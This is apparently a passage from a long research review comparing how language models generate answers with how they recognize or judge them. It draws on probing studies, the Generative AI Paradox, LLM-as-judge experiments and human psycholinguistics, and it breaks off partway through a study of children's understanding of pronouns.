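Reasoning does help recall compared with no reasoning at all. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as stored if a model could supply it in its original context in at least one of two tests, and as known if the model could answer all four questions about it. In models designed to reason, reasoning recovered 40% to 65% of the facts that were stored but not known without it. The number of such facts depends on the definitions, because the standard for storage is easier to meet. If a model had an independent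 90% chance of passing each test, 99% of the facts would count as stored and only 66% as known.

Even meaningless reasoning can help a model recall facts. In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) replaced Gemini-2.5-Flash's reasoning with the words "Let me think", repeated to match the original length. Accuracy rose from 20.6% without reasoning to 26.2% with this filler on one set of factual questions, and from 45.7% to 55.4% on another. On the first set, more filler helped up to 2,048 tokens and then became less useful. Real reasoning helped more, largely because the model wrote down related facts that led it to the answer.

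These results are compatible with those of Davidson and colleagues, who never turned reasoning off. A small amount of reasoning may bring most of the benefit, and few related facts could help a model recall an old lottery draw.

### One store of knowledge with two thresholds

A yes-or-no decision may need less exposure than recall because the right answer only has to look better than a typical wrong one, whereas a model using greedy decoding will recall it only if it beats every rival. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, make a related argument by turning a generator's own probabilities into a validator. If there are E possible wrong answers, this validator accepts any answer with a probability above 1/E. With V valid answers, they prove that

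generator's error rate ≥ 2 × validator's error rate − V/E − δ

Here δ measures how badly calibrated the generator is, and the validator judges an equal mix of right answers and random wrong ones. When V/E and δ are small, the generator's error rate is at least about twice the validator's.

Suppose we ask a model for someone's birthday. The model gives the right date a probability of 5%, one wrong date 8%, and the other 363 wrong dates about 0.24% each. Greedy decoding produces the 8% date, and sampling produces the right one only about once in 20 tries. But with 364 wrong dates, the validator's threshold is about 0.27%, so it accepts the right date and rejects all but one of the wrong ones.

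All three of Davidson and colleagues' main findings would follow from a single set of probabilities:

- During learning, the right answer passes the validator's threshold long before it overtakes its strongest rival.
- Training on unrelated facts can push the right answer below a rival while leaving it above the threshold.
- After an update, the new answer might have a probability of 90% and the old one 5%. The model produces the new answer, but both are above the threshold.

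The findings therefore do not establish that recall and recognition are distinct abilities, because a model with one store of knowledge and two thresholds would behave in much the same way.

However, real verdicts do not come from a simple threshold. A question that includes the candidate answer gives the model an extra clue. This may help explain the "reversal curse", where a model learns a fact in one direction but fails to recall it in the other. For example, a model may know where the band Oasis played its first gig but not which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club. Calderon and colleagues found that GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of facts in the original direction and 74% in reverse. In multiple-choice tests, reversed questions were no harder for any of the 13 models.

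Calderon and colleagues conclude that the models associate the two names in both directions but have trouble recalling one from the other. However, a one-way link from the band to the club would also explain the results, because a model can follow it once it sees "Oasis" among the options. The model could then recognize the answer without being able to recall it, even though both tasks use the same stored fact.

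Other evidence is harder to explain with a single set of probabilities. Verdicts still outperformed frequency-corrected answer probabilities in two of the three tasks that Rodriguez and colleagues tested in 2026. In *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, training on verdicts alone improved answers about as much as training on answers did, but training on answers did not bring a comparable improvement in verdicts. This suggests that judging involves some skill of its own.

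A general ability to tell true statements from false ones may even develop after recall. In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers on pairs of statements that were either both true or both random. The models memorized the facts within about 1,000 training batches. A probe, which is a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity, could separate true statements from false ones only after about 7,500 batches.

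The order is less clear in Pythia-6.9B, an open model whose developers saved copies during pretraining. After 10,000 steps, it recalled 54.7% of the tested facts, and a probe for whether the preceding statements were true had an AUROC of 66.7%. By the end of pretraining, recall had risen to 87.5% and the probe's AUROC to 83.1%. The two measures have different scales, so comparing them doesn't show which ability came first.

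These probes look for a signal of truth that many facts share, whereas Davidson and colleagues tested whether models recognized particular facts. Their models could already answer yes-or-no questions, so they may have needed little exposure to a new fact before they could recognize it. In a model that is still learning to judge, recognition might not come before recall.

Davidson and colleagues did not test this, since they added their facts after pretraining. They also used only facts that take a single step to recall, presented in short sentences that each stated the whole fact. Ordinary text is less direct and repeats most facts less often, so they expect larger gaps outside their experiments.

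## Correct information inside the model that its answers do not show

A model that recognizes a fact it cannot recall must hold some information about it. If the model can't recognize the fact either, it may hold no information about it, or it may hold information that affects neither its answers nor its judgments. Researchers try to distinguish these two possibilities by training probes on the model's internal activity.

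### How a probe works

For every token, each layer of a language model computes a list of numbers called a hidden state. Qwen 2.5 7B, a small open model from Alibaba, has 28 layers, and each of its hidden states contains 3,584 numbers. The usual probe is linear, which means that it multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and turns the total into a probability:

P(correct) = σ(w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + b)

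Here h₁, h₂ and so on are the numbers in the hidden state, and σ converts the total to a number between 0 and 1. To train the probe, researchers label a set of answers as right or wrong, record the hidden state for each, and fit the weights and b to predict the labels, leaving the language model unchanged. They then test the probe on new questions.

If a model gives wrong verdicts but a linear probe can separate right answers from wrong ones, the information is present in the model but does not reach its output. If the probe fails, the model may lack the information, or may hold it in a form the probe cannot read.

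A successful probe can also mislead, because it may rely on cues in the text or on patterns in its training labels. Researchers check for this by training a second probe on shuffled labels, training a classifier on the text alone, and comparing the probe with scores from the model's own output.

### Right answers that a model never produces

Gekhman and colleagues used probes to define hidden knowledge in *Inside-Out*. For each question, they pair every right candidate answer with every wrong one and calculate

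K = pairs in which the right answer scores higher / all pairs

*External* scores use only the model's output probabilities, including its P(True), while *internal* scores can also use its hidden states. A model has hidden knowledge if an internal score gives a clearly higher K than every external score.

One of the paper's questions is which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus. BMW makes an engine with the same name, so "BMW" is a tempting mistake. Pairing each of the two right answers with each of the four wrong ones gives eight pairs. Gemma-2-9B's answer probabilities rank the right answer higher in three of these pairs, its P(True) in five, and the probe in all eight.

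The full study tested three open models, with seven to nine billion parameters, on about 1,700 questions about spouses, authors, record labels and manufacturers. The probe beat every external score for every model and type of question. The best external score was always P(True), the model's own verdict. The probe's K was on average 40% higher than that of P(True) in relative terms, as in a rise from 50% to 70%. The difference was 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama-3-8B. The probe's lead over answer probabilities was larger.

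A probe could spot errors well just by learning which questions the model tends to get wrong. To prevent this, Gekhman and colleagues trained their probe on questions that the model had answered correctly under greedy decoding, with one right and one wrong answer for each.

For 56% of the questions, none of the 1,000 sampled answers was right, so the researchers added the right answer. For 9% of all questions, the probe ranked this added answer above every wrong one. This is unlikely to be luck, because the paper's counts for the spouse questions imply an average of more than 200 distinct wrong answers per question, and a random score would rarely put the right answer first.

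The wording of the answers may have helped the probe, however. In its training data, the right answers all matched the wording of the source database, while the wrong ones were the model's own samples. The added answers also matched the database's wording, so a probe that learned to favour that style would have an advantage. A classifier that saw only the text of each answer would show how large that advantage was. A right answer may also go unsampled because its wording is rare, as Rodriguez and colleagues argue. For example, "Volvo" appeared in the 1,000 samples, but "Volvo Buses" never did.

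### What else a probe might be reading

Earlier experiments show that a probe's success can depend heavily on the difficulty of the question. In *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024) tried to use probes to detect errors in answers that models wrote freely. The probes worked best on the tokens that state the answer, such as "Hartford" in a sentence about the capital of Connecticut. The table gives the AUROC for Mistral-7B-Instruct, using the better version of each output score.

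| Method | Trivia | Resolving pronouns | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| P(True) | 74% | 45% | 60% |
| Token probabilities | 75% | 59% | 71% |
| Probe at the end of the question | 76% | 82% | 72% |
| Probe on the answer tokens | 85% | 92% | 92% |

The probe at the end of the question, before the model had written anything, did at least as well as the output scores. There was no answer yet to assess, so the probe was probably detecting which questions the model tends to get wrong. But question difficulty doesn't fully explain the results. When Orgad and colleagues used a probe to choose among 30 sampled answers to the same question, accuracy rose by 30 to 40 points for some kinds of error.

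Probes also transfer poorly. A probe trained on one dataset rarely did better than token probabilities on another, except when the two tasks needed similar skills. Orgad and colleagues conclude that models have several signals of truth, each tied to a skill. The probes may also have learned features of their training datasets. Servedio et al. (2025) raise the related concern that many earlier studies used artificial statements, which limits what those studies can show about text a model writes itself.

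Some errors may be hard to detect from a model's internal states. In *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2026) found a class of errors whose hidden states largely overlap with those of correct answers. They argue that internal states mainly reflect whether the model is recalling knowledge rather than whether the result is true.

Another objection is that a probe learns from labelled examples, while the model usually gets only a prompt. In *Cognitive Dissonance*, Liu, Casper and colleagues (2023) compared probes with the outputs of two older models. On a set of true and false claims, GPT-J scored 50.4% when asked and its probe scored 71.0%. But when they fine-tuned GPT2-XL on labelled examples, its answers scored 4.0 points higher than the probe on the same kind of claims and 6.9 points higher on science questions. The probe still scored 1.7 points higher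 on a set of general yes-or-no questions.

Liu and colleagues also found that when the probe and the output disagreed, at least one of them was usually uncertain. The probe's advantage came largely from better calibration. Cases where the probe was confidently right and the output confidently wrong were common only on the true and false claims. Averaging the two predictions beat the probe alone in four of six comparisons, so the outputs also contained information that the probe missed.

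*Revealing economic facts* (2025) found that a linear probe trained on a language model's hidden states, with a few dozen labelled examples, often estimated economic statistics better than the model's written answers did. The labels can't explain this result, because a few dozen examples can train a probe to read a statistic from hidden states but can't supply its value for places outside the training set. The result held for models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, including a reasoning model.

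The benefit of using hidden states is smaller when the comparison includes other information. In *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (2026), adding hidden states to an error detector that already used the model's outputs raised its AUROC by 0.2 to 6.0 points. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026), hidden states predicted correctness at most about three points better than features of the prompt did.

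### Verdicts lost at a threshold

Much of the information that probes find may already be in the output probabilities. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) asked models whether each of 1,200 conclusions, half of them valid, followed from a set of premises. Qwen3-0.6B answered yes every time, so its accuracy was 50%, but its log-odds for yes were usually higher when the conclusion was valid. Accuracy rose to 81% when the researchers moved the threshold for yes to a value fitted on other logical structures.

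| Measure | Qwen3-0.6B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of written verdicts | 50.0% | 93.2% | 84.8% |
| AUROC of the log-odds | 88.7% | 97.9% | 98.0% |
| AUROC of the probe | 96.4% | 98.9% | 98.9% |
| Accuracy with an adjusted threshold | 81.0% | 92.7% | 94.2% |

The probe beat the log-odds by nearly eight points in the smallest model and by about one point in the others. The 8B model's written verdicts were worse than the 4B model's, mainly because 113 of its replies contained neither "yes" nor "no".

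A bad threshold can't explain the gap that Gekhman and colleagues found, because their measure K depends only on how a score ranks the answers. Another result from Villuri and colleagues is more relevant to this gap. When models wrote conclusions instead of judging them, ten visible features of the text, such as length and format, predicted correctness at least as well as probes did.

Thresholds matter in larger models too. In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) had commercial models judge whether people or AI had written short German chat messages. Claude Opus 4.6 labelled at most 14% of its own messages as AI-written, but its confidence ratings had an AUROC of 69% to 90%, depending on the prompt, so a different threshold would have identified many more. GPT-5.4-mini's ratings had an AUROC of 20% to 34%, which means they tended to rank the messages in reverse, and changing the threshold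 would not fix that.

### Answers that contradict the information

Laubrock found more reversals in open models, where he could also train probes. The probes separated human from AI text well, but the models' answers often ranked the texts backwards. Post-training, which turns a base model into an assistant, made the answers less sensitive to authorship on average. However, it improved answers about whether negated statements were true. Probes could distinguish true from false statements almost perfectly in every model, but several base models' answers did not reflect this distinction until after post-training.

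A small amount of training can change the direction of these answers. When Laubrock added 2,000 correctly labelled judgments of news texts to the training data, answers improved on newspaper and textbook passages but reversed on chat messages.

Ding and Zhang (2026), in *Causal Tongue-Tie*, gave models evidence that contradicts common sense, for example that smoking prevents lung cancer in a fictional world. On 80 such items, eight models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters gave the answer supported by the evidence only 35% to 53% of the time. Probes recovered that answer at least 96.9% of the time. Ding and Zhang trained the probes only on items where the evidence agreed with common sense, so the probes could not have learned from the labels to contradict common sense.

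### Changing the internal activity

A probe shows that information is readable, but the model may not use it. To test this, researchers change the hidden state and see whether the output changes. Ding and Zhang did this in Qwen2.5-7B, using a *direction*, a particular weighted combination of the numbers in the hidden state, that tracks the answer:

- **Removing the direction.** Swapping cause and effect in a question normally changes the model's output probabilities. Removing the direction eliminated 96.3% of that change on average across 30 ordinary pairs, while removing a random direction had almost no effect.
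- **Pushing along the direction.** This changed accuracy on the items that contradict common sense by at most 2.5 points.
- **Replacing the whole hidden state.** Ding and Zhang took 42 items that the model had answered wrongly and inserted a state from a matching common-sense item. This corrected 57% of the answers, compared with 31% for a random state.

The removal test suggests that the model uses information along this direction, at least on ordinary questions. The replacement test shows that a different state can produce the right answer, but not that the model's original state contained usable information. The new state came from another prompt and was inserted near the end of the network, where it largely determines the next token.

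In *Interpretability without actionability*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) asked Qwen 2.5 7B to identify urgent cases among 400 patient descriptions. The model caught 45% of the 144 urgent cases, while a probe trained on its internal activations separated urgent cases from the rest with an AUROC of 98.2%. The researchers describe this as a 53-point gap, but a detection rate at one threshold is not comparable with an AUROC, which summarizes performance across all thresholds. The probe may also have relied on signs of where the text came from. A physician wrote 132 of the urgent cases, while 188 of the 256 other cases were real patient messages. A classifier using only the source of each text would reach an AUROC of about 83%.

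Basu and colleagues then added a direction to the hidden state to make the model catch more hazards. At the highest strength, this corrected 19 of 79 missed hazards and undid 4 of 65 correct detections. At a tenth of that strength, it corrected 5, while a random direction corrected 7.

Even successful steering is hard to interpret. The steering vectors in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) were much larger than natural changes in the models' activations. In a Qwen model, a vector for a different task, scaled to the same size, had a slightly larger effect than the vector for the intended task.

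Laubrock swapped hidden states between versions of the same model from before and after training, rather than using artificial vectors. From the middle layers onward, the states at the positions after the statement carried the improvement on negated statements. This suggests that much of the improvement came from how the model used its information about the statement. In earlier layers, the representation of the statement also contributed, strongly in one of four models.

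### Consequences for the three explanations

Measurement artifacts explain much of the gap between probes and verdicts. Many wrong verdicts come from a bad threshold, and part of the probes' apparent advantage comes from their training labels or from cues in the text. These artifacts do not easily explain the reversed rankings or the probes' success on evidence that contradicts common sense.

Gekhman and colleagues' results fit the view that generating and judging are separate abilities. Their probe needs a candidate answer to read, so the answers that the model never produced could be cases of recognition without recall.

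The best evidence that a model's judgment can fail to control its output comes from Ding and Zhang and from Laubrock. In their experiments, the prompt contains the relevant information, so the model has it before it responds. But the model responds with a verdict, so these experiments show it failing to express information when it judges an answer. They do not show a model writing an answer despite judging it wrong. To show that, researchers would need to identify the right answer from activity recorded before the model writes, and then change what it writes by altering that activity.

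## When models produce better than they judge

In most of the gaps described so far, the validator recognizes right answers that the generator misses. Some studies report the reverse, in which models write well but fail simple questions about the same material. The best known is *The Generative AI Paradox*, which tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and several image models in 2023. Its scores are now out of date, but later papers still cite it as evidence that models can produce things they don't understand.

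### A comparison with people

In people, understanding usually comes before expert production. Someone who can write a good summary can nearly always pick one out. The paradox is that generative models may lack this order. Let g be performance at generating on a task t, and u performance on tests of understanding. The hypothesis is then

if g(human, t) = g(model, t), then u(human, t) − u(model, t) > ε

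where ε is a reasonably large margin. In words, a model understands less than we would expect of a person who generates equally well.

The hypothesis can hold even when the model judges more accurately than it generates. Suppose a person and a model both write acceptable answers to 70% of questions, and the person then judges 97% of candidate answers correctly and the model 85%. The model's accuracy gap is +15 points, but the hypothesis holds because the person's gap is larger, at +27 points.

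The study uses two kinds of test. In *selective* tests, the model must pick the right output from several candidates. In *interrogative* tests, it must answer questions about something a model has generated.

### Choosing the right text or image

For text, the researchers used 13 datasets covering dialogue, reading comprehension, summarization, common sense and inference. Crowd workers rated the models' responses, and the models then had to pick the dataset's reference answer from a list. In 10 of the 13 datasets, at least one model did better than people at generating responses but worse at selecting the answer, and in seven of them both models did.

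For images, Midjourney generated pictures from written prompts. Separate models (versions of CLIP and OpenCLIP) then chose which of two images fitted a prompt better.

| Source of prompts | Midjourney's success at drawing | Best model at choosing | People at choosing |
|---|---|---|---|
| COCO | 85.0% | 87.5% | 92.9% |
| PaintSkill | 80.4% | 85.4% | 99.3% |
| T2ICompBench | 71.2% | 88.0% | 97.0% |
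| DrawBench | 62.6% | 84.5% | 100% |

On every set, the best model at choosing scored higher than Midjourney did at drawing, although guessing gets 50% on the choice and Midjourney had four attempts at each prompt. The case for a paradox therefore depends on the comparison with people, and the researchers assumed, without testing, that average people would draw worse than Midjourney. The drawing and choosing results also come from different models, so they can't show that any one model produces what it fails to understand.

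The models fell further behind people when the wrong options were harder to tell from the right one. On the XSUM news articles, GPT-4 always found the right summary among unrelated ones, but only 19% of the time among subtly wrong ones. The largest OpenCLIP model scored nearly 100% when the wrong image came from another prompt, and 63% to 71% when it was a failed attempt at the same prompt. People scored 86% to 100% on those harder images and also stayed accurate on the harder texts.

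### What hard distractors measure

GPT-4's score of 19% is below the 20% or more that guessing would get with five options or fewer, so something probably drew the model towards the wrong summaries.

GPT-4's mistakes probably stem from how the researchers made the wrong summaries. They swapped up to two names or other entities in the source text and had GPT-4 write a summary of the altered version. To judge correctly, GPT-4 then had to reject text in its own style and choose a summary written by a person. In later experiments by Panickssery and colleagues, GPT-4 preferred its own XSUM summaries to those of other writers. Crowd workers in the paradox study also often preferred GPT-4's responses to the human ones, citing their length and style. GPT-4 still missed factual errors that people caught, but a fairer test would use right and wrong summaries by the same writer.

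The two tasks also differ in difficulty. Many replies can continue a conversation acceptably, but only one option in the selective test counts as right. A model can write good replies without detecting the details needed to choose the right option, such as whether a name matches one in a long article.

The human scores also overstated how well a typical person would do. The researchers recruited the 130 workers who did best in a qualifying round and, for text, took the majority verdict of three. If each worker is right 90% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right 97.2% of the time. GPT-4's scores did not use a majority vote. The human score for generating came from the datasets' reference answers, whose writers had not gone through the qualifying round. The hypothesis compares generation and understanding in the same person, which the study did not measure.

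### Questions about a model's own output

In the interrogative tests for text, a model might write an article to fit a given summary and then have to pick that summary from a list. The researchers kept only texts that people had judged correct. The models still often answered wrongly, and people did better on the same questions. For images, people answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly, the leading BLIP-2 model 85% to 91%, and Google's Bard 56% to 74%. The researchers assumed, but did not test, that people could answer such questions about their own work almost perfectly.

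Some of GPT-4's listed mistakes are debatable. In one story about three friends building a house, two put up the frame, walls and roof, and the third handles the plumbing. GPT-4 answered that the story suggests the plumbing came after the walls. The researchers marked this wrong because plumbing usually goes in first, but the story doesn't include that fact.

But on tasks with exact constraints, such as writing a 10-word sentence with particular words in third, seventh and tenth place, GPT-4 was often better at checking its text than at writing it. The direction of the gap therefore depends on the task even within this study. Davidson and colleagues, whose models learned to recognize facts before they could recall them, also note that the two patterns may have different causes.

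### Grading trivia answers

Trivia allows a more direct comparison, because the same model can answer a question and grade other answers to it. *The Generative AI Paradox in Evaluation* (Oh, Kim and colleagues, 2024) tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Google's PaLM-2 on 905 questions. Each model then graded the others' answers and those of Vicuna-13b, a weaker open model. The bottom row of this table gives the approximate score of a grader that always returns the more common verdict.

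| Validator | Accuracy at answering | Grading GPT-3.5 | Grading GPT-4 | Grading PaLM-2 | Grading Vicuna |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 79% | – | 78% | 77% | 33% |
| GPT-4 | 88% | 88% | – | 87% | 64% |
| PaLM-2 | 66% | 79% | 79% | – | 52% |
| Always the commoner verdict | – | 79% | 88% | 66% | 54% |

On average, GPT-3.5 graded 62% of answers correctly and GPT-4 graded 80% correctly, both below their accuracy at answering. PaLM-2 graded 70% correctly, slightly above its accuracy at answering.

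Oh and colleagues point out that most of the shortfall comes from Vicuna. Without it, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 grade about as accurately as they answer, and PaLM-2 grades 13 points better than it answers. The problem with Vicuna was partly the format of its responses, some of which listed four possible answers without choosing one. GPT-4 marked one of these "incorrect" and another "I don't know".

However, leaving Vicuna out makes the validators look better than they are. GPT-4 beat the bottom row on all three sets of answers, GPT-3.5 on only one, and PaLM-2 on none. The paper's counts show why:

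| Validator | Right answers accepted, on questions it had answered correctly | Wrong answers accepted, on the same questions | Right answers accepted, on questions it had got wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 86% | 68% | 73% |
| GPT-4 | 79% | 20% | 78% |
| PaLM-2 | 91% | 84% | 89% |

PaLM-2 accepted 84% of wrong answers to questions it had answered correctly. Although it had the information needed to reject them, that information had little effect on its verdicts.

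The last column covers what Oh and colleagues call unfaithful evaluation, where a model correctly grades an answer that it could not produce. They find this paradoxical, but it could happen because the model recognizes an answer it cannot recall, or because it grades leniently. Leniency is the more likely explanation for GPT-3.5 and PaLM-2, which accepted nearly as many wrong answers as correct ones. GPT-4 accepted few wrong answers, so it probably did recognize some answers it could not recall, although its figure comes from only 45 cases.

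### Defining a concept and failing to apply it

In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) compare explaining a concept with using it. They argue that exams work for people because people misunderstand things in a limited number of ways. For example, someone who can define a haiku can normally recognize one. They call a set of questions a *keystone* if no person could answer them all correctly without understanding the concept. A model has *potemkin understanding* if it answers the keystone correctly but gets other uses of the concept wrong. The name comes from Potemkin villages, facades built to look like real settlements.

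In one example, GPT-4o correctly explained the ABAB rhyme scheme, wrote lines that did not rhyme, and then recognized that they didn't. The model failed only at generation, since its explanation and its judgment of the lines were both correct.

"Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models" tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. After a correct definition, their "potemkin rate" was 0.55 for classifying examples and 0.40 for both writing examples under constraints and editing them. The classification rate is double the error rate, so that guessing scores 1. The models therefore misclassified about 28% of examples and wrote 40% incorrectly. They look better at writing examples than at classifying them only when the classification errors are doubled to correct for guessing.

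Mancoridis and colleagues doubled only the classification rate, so the 40% figures are ordinary error rates. A forum critique, *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, argues that the doubling inflates the results, but it wrongly halves all three rates to undo it.

The critique is more persuasive in its comparison with people, who also memorize definitions they can't apply. Mancoridis and colleagues describe one such combination of answers as "irreconcilable with any answer that a human would give", but they did not give the tests to people. Some of the tests may be hard for people too. In the psychology questions, for example, models had to decide whether Reddit posts showed particular biases, and the answer key was the majority opinion of three psychologists.

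Mancoridis and colleagues also asked models to write an example or a deliberate non-example of a concept, and later to classify what they had written. GPT-4o contradicted itself in 32% of cases and Claude 3.5 in about 31%. Two reasoning models, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, did so in about 2%. DeepSeek-V3, which does not reason first, did so in about 7%, so reasoning may explain only part of the difference.

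In a further test, models wrote new questions related to ones they had answered correctly, gave right and slightly wrong answers to them, and graded those answers. In 31% of cases, the grade conflicted with whether the answer was meant to be right. Each conflict implies a mistake in either the writing or the grading, so the models made a mistake in at least 31% of cases. The paper doubles this figure to 0.62 and incorrectly calls the result a lower bound.

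The conflict rate for o3-mini was 33%, although it hardly ever rejected its own examples. The critique does not settle why. One possibility is that slightly wrong answers are easy to miss. If half the answers were deliberately wrong, a validator that accepted everything would produce a conflict rate of 50%. Three of the models reached 41% to 43%.

### Whether better generators are also better judges

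A model can judge worse than it generates and still judge better than other models. Liu, Liu and Cohan (2025), in *On Evaluating LLM Alignment by Evaluating LLMs as Judges*, ranked 15 models by the quality of their responses and again by the accuracy of their verdicts, using GPT-4o as the reference for both. On a scale where 1 means an identical order, the two rankings had a correlation of 0.971 on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult technical requests, and 0.839 on the more open-ended AlpacaEval.

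These figures leave out more than half of the comparisons, because GPT-4o changed its choice in them when the researchers swapped the order of the responses. With those comparisons included, the correlations fall to 0.793 and 0.743. Using GPT-4o for both rankings could also inflate them, since a model with preferences similar to GPT-4o's would rank high in both. But accuracy at judging also predicted how people ranked 23 models on Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote between responses. The correlation with that ranking was 0.856 with GPT-4o's verdicts as the standard and 0.885 with those of Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

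How well models generate and how well they judge are less closely related among models of similar quality. Claude 3.5 Haiku ranked above Qwen2.5-72B on Chatbot Arena, but Qwen scored higher at judging, by 79.2 to 62.0 under GPT-4o's standard and 72.7 to 62.0 under Claude's.

Generation accuracy and judging accuracy can also be highly correlated across models that all judge worse than they generate. For example, if three models generate with 60%, 70% and 80% accuracy and judge with 50%, 55% and 60% accuracy, both measures rank them in the same order.

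The link between answering well and judging well is weaker on individual questions. Lin, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do Before You Judge*, had 11 models answer questions from 21 tasks and judge weaker models' answers to the same questions. Models that answered better were generally better judges. But once the researchers controlled for whether the judged answer was right, a model's ability to answer a particular question was only weakly related to whether it judged the other model's answer correctly.

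Without that control, a validator that accepted everything would seem to judge better on easy questions, which it can also answer.

The same tendency to accept too many answers can explain a large gap in Llama 3.1 405B's results on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions. Its F1 score for judging was 88.8% on questions it could answer and 32.7% on those it could not. F1 combines the share of accepted answers that are right with the share of right answers accepted. If 80% of the candidate answers were right in the first group and 20% in the second, a validator that accepted everything would score 89% and 33%. The real shares may differ, but for all 11 models the share of answers accepted was higher than the share that was right, by 11 to 22 percentage points on average.

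When Lin and colleagues gave each model its own answer as a reference, the correlation between answering and judging rose by 0.35 on average. Some of that increase follows from the method, because a model that relies on its own answer to judge will tend to judge wrongly when that answer is wrong.

Sun, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *S2J*, looked only at problems that a model had solved. When asked to choose between two responses to those problems, models chose the worse one 14.9% to 35.2% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. When the prompt included the correct answer, judging accuracy rose to about 95% for all the models, so they were able to follow the format and compare responses. They often failed to work out the answer while judging, even though they had found it when asked to solve the problem. Training a small Qwen model to solve each problem before judging raised its average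 judging accuracy from 67.0% to 72.7%.

Some of these "solved" problems were probably lucky guesses. On GPQA, a set of hard science questions with four options each, the small Qwen model chose the worse response for 44.5% of the problems it had solved, which is close to chance. But luck is a poor explanation for its 33.7% failure rate on mathematics problems, where answers are hard to guess. On those problems, the model seems to have had an ability that it didn't use when judging.

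### Newer models

More recent image models show the opposite of the 2023 pattern. *GENIUS* (2026) tested models that both interpret and generate images, and turned its drawing tasks into questions about what the prompt required. Models often answered correctly but failed to draw what was required. *GIR-Bench* (2025) found that models could have the necessary knowledge but fail to use it when drawing, for example when they had to infer which landmark a prompt meant. The paper suggests that many of these systems pass too little information from the language model to the part that draws. Because each system has both abilities, these results are better evidence about a single model than Midjourney's pictures and CLIP's choices were.

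For text, *Judging Is Not Enumerating* found that models were better at judging whether an answer was acceptable than at listing all acceptable answers. Claude Opus nearly closed this gap on algorithmic tasks and GPT-5.1 on numerical ones, but both still had a large gap on code.

*Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem* (2026) tested 14 models on pairs of problems that differed in one detail, which made one version impossible. Claude Opus 4.8 stated the flaw in eight of the impossible problems that it failed to reject. In five of these, it still returned numbers for a state that could not exist, such as the forces in a structure loaded past the point of collapse. These are only five cases, but they come close to showing that a model can give an answer despite having identified what is wrong with it, which the probing experiments could not show. In 14 of 30 impossible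 problems, Claude Sonnet 5 instead ran the check that reveals the flaw but drew the wrong conclusion from it.

Newer models still make poor judgments, but often about the same material that they generate badly. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026), a model compared responses revised with and without a user's feedback, in cases where the feedback should have made the response better. It chose the better response 87.7% of the time for requests where it could have made the improvement itself, and 72.2% of the time for requests where it could not. This pattern would be surprising if models were much better at generating than at judging. But none of these newer studies compares models with people who generate equally well, so the original hypothesis remains untested on current models.

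## Differences between producing and judging in people

*The Generative AI Paradox* assumes that people understand a thing before they can produce it, which is often true. But psychologists and linguists have also found people who misjudge what they produce correctly, and people who contradict themselves because two questions led them to think in different ways.

### Judging ahead of producing

The best-known example of people judging a word correctly before they can produce it comes from Jean Berko and Roger Brown, who in 1960 described a boy who called his inflatable plastic fish a "fis". When adults asked "Is this your fis?", he rejected the word, as Fandom's psychology encyclopedia recounts. He accepted "fish" but went on saying "fis". The usual conclusion is that he could hear the difference between the sounds before he could make it. His "fis" may also have differed slightly from the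 adults' imitation in a way that he noticed and they did not.

Infants also understand many words before they can say them. Part of this gap comes from how researchers test comprehension. A child can show that she understands "ball" by looking at the correct one of two objects, which gives her a 50% chance of guessing right, but to say "ball" she has to recall the word and pronounce it.

In adults, the nearest equivalent is the difference between recognition and recall. After studying a list of words, people can usually pick out more of them from a longer list than they can write down unaided. They also recall common words better than rare ones but recognize rare words better than common ones. This second finding is evidence against one explanation of the first, which is that both tests depend only on how strongly a word is remembered and recognition requires less strength. If that were right,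 the same words should be easier on both tests.

Another explanation divides recall into two steps: memory generates candidates, and the person checks whether each is familiar. Recognition skips the first step because the test supplies the candidate. Common words could have an advantage in the first step and rare words in the second. This explanation is incomplete, because it implies that people can recognize every word they can recall, and in 1973 Endel Tulving and Donald Thomson showed that they can't always. Their participants studied words alongside weakly related cues, such as "chair" with the cue "glue". They later failed to recognize some of these words in a different context, yet recalled them when they saw the original cues. Recognition is therefore easier than recall only when its cues are good enough, which is a reason to expect that whether a language model finds generating or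 judging easier also depends on the prompt.

### Pronouns that children use correctly but misread

Young children can show the opposite pattern with pronouns. In "The elephant is hitting him", adults take "him" to mean someone other than the elephant. Many children accept the sentence for a picture of an elephant hitting itself, although they would say "himself" if they described the picture. In a 1990 experiment by Chien and Wexler, five-year-olds accepted the wrong reading of a similar sentence about half the time, according to *Children's Understanding of Principle B in ACD Constructions* (Kiguchi and Thornton, 2002).

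In *Children's Pronoun Interpretation Problems Are Related to Theory of Mind and Inhibition*, Kuijper, Hartman and Hendriks (2021) gave both kinds of task to 121 Dutch-speaking children aged 6 to 12. Some of the children had autism or attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder (ADHD), but the groups did not differ significantly in how well they understood pronouns. This table shows the results for the 38 children with neither diagnosis.

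| Task | Correct |
|---|---|
| Accept "him" for a picture of one animal hitting another | 98% |
| Reject "him" for a picture of an animal hitting itself | 87% |
| Accept or reject "himself" | 99–100% |
| Describe the pictures | 100% |

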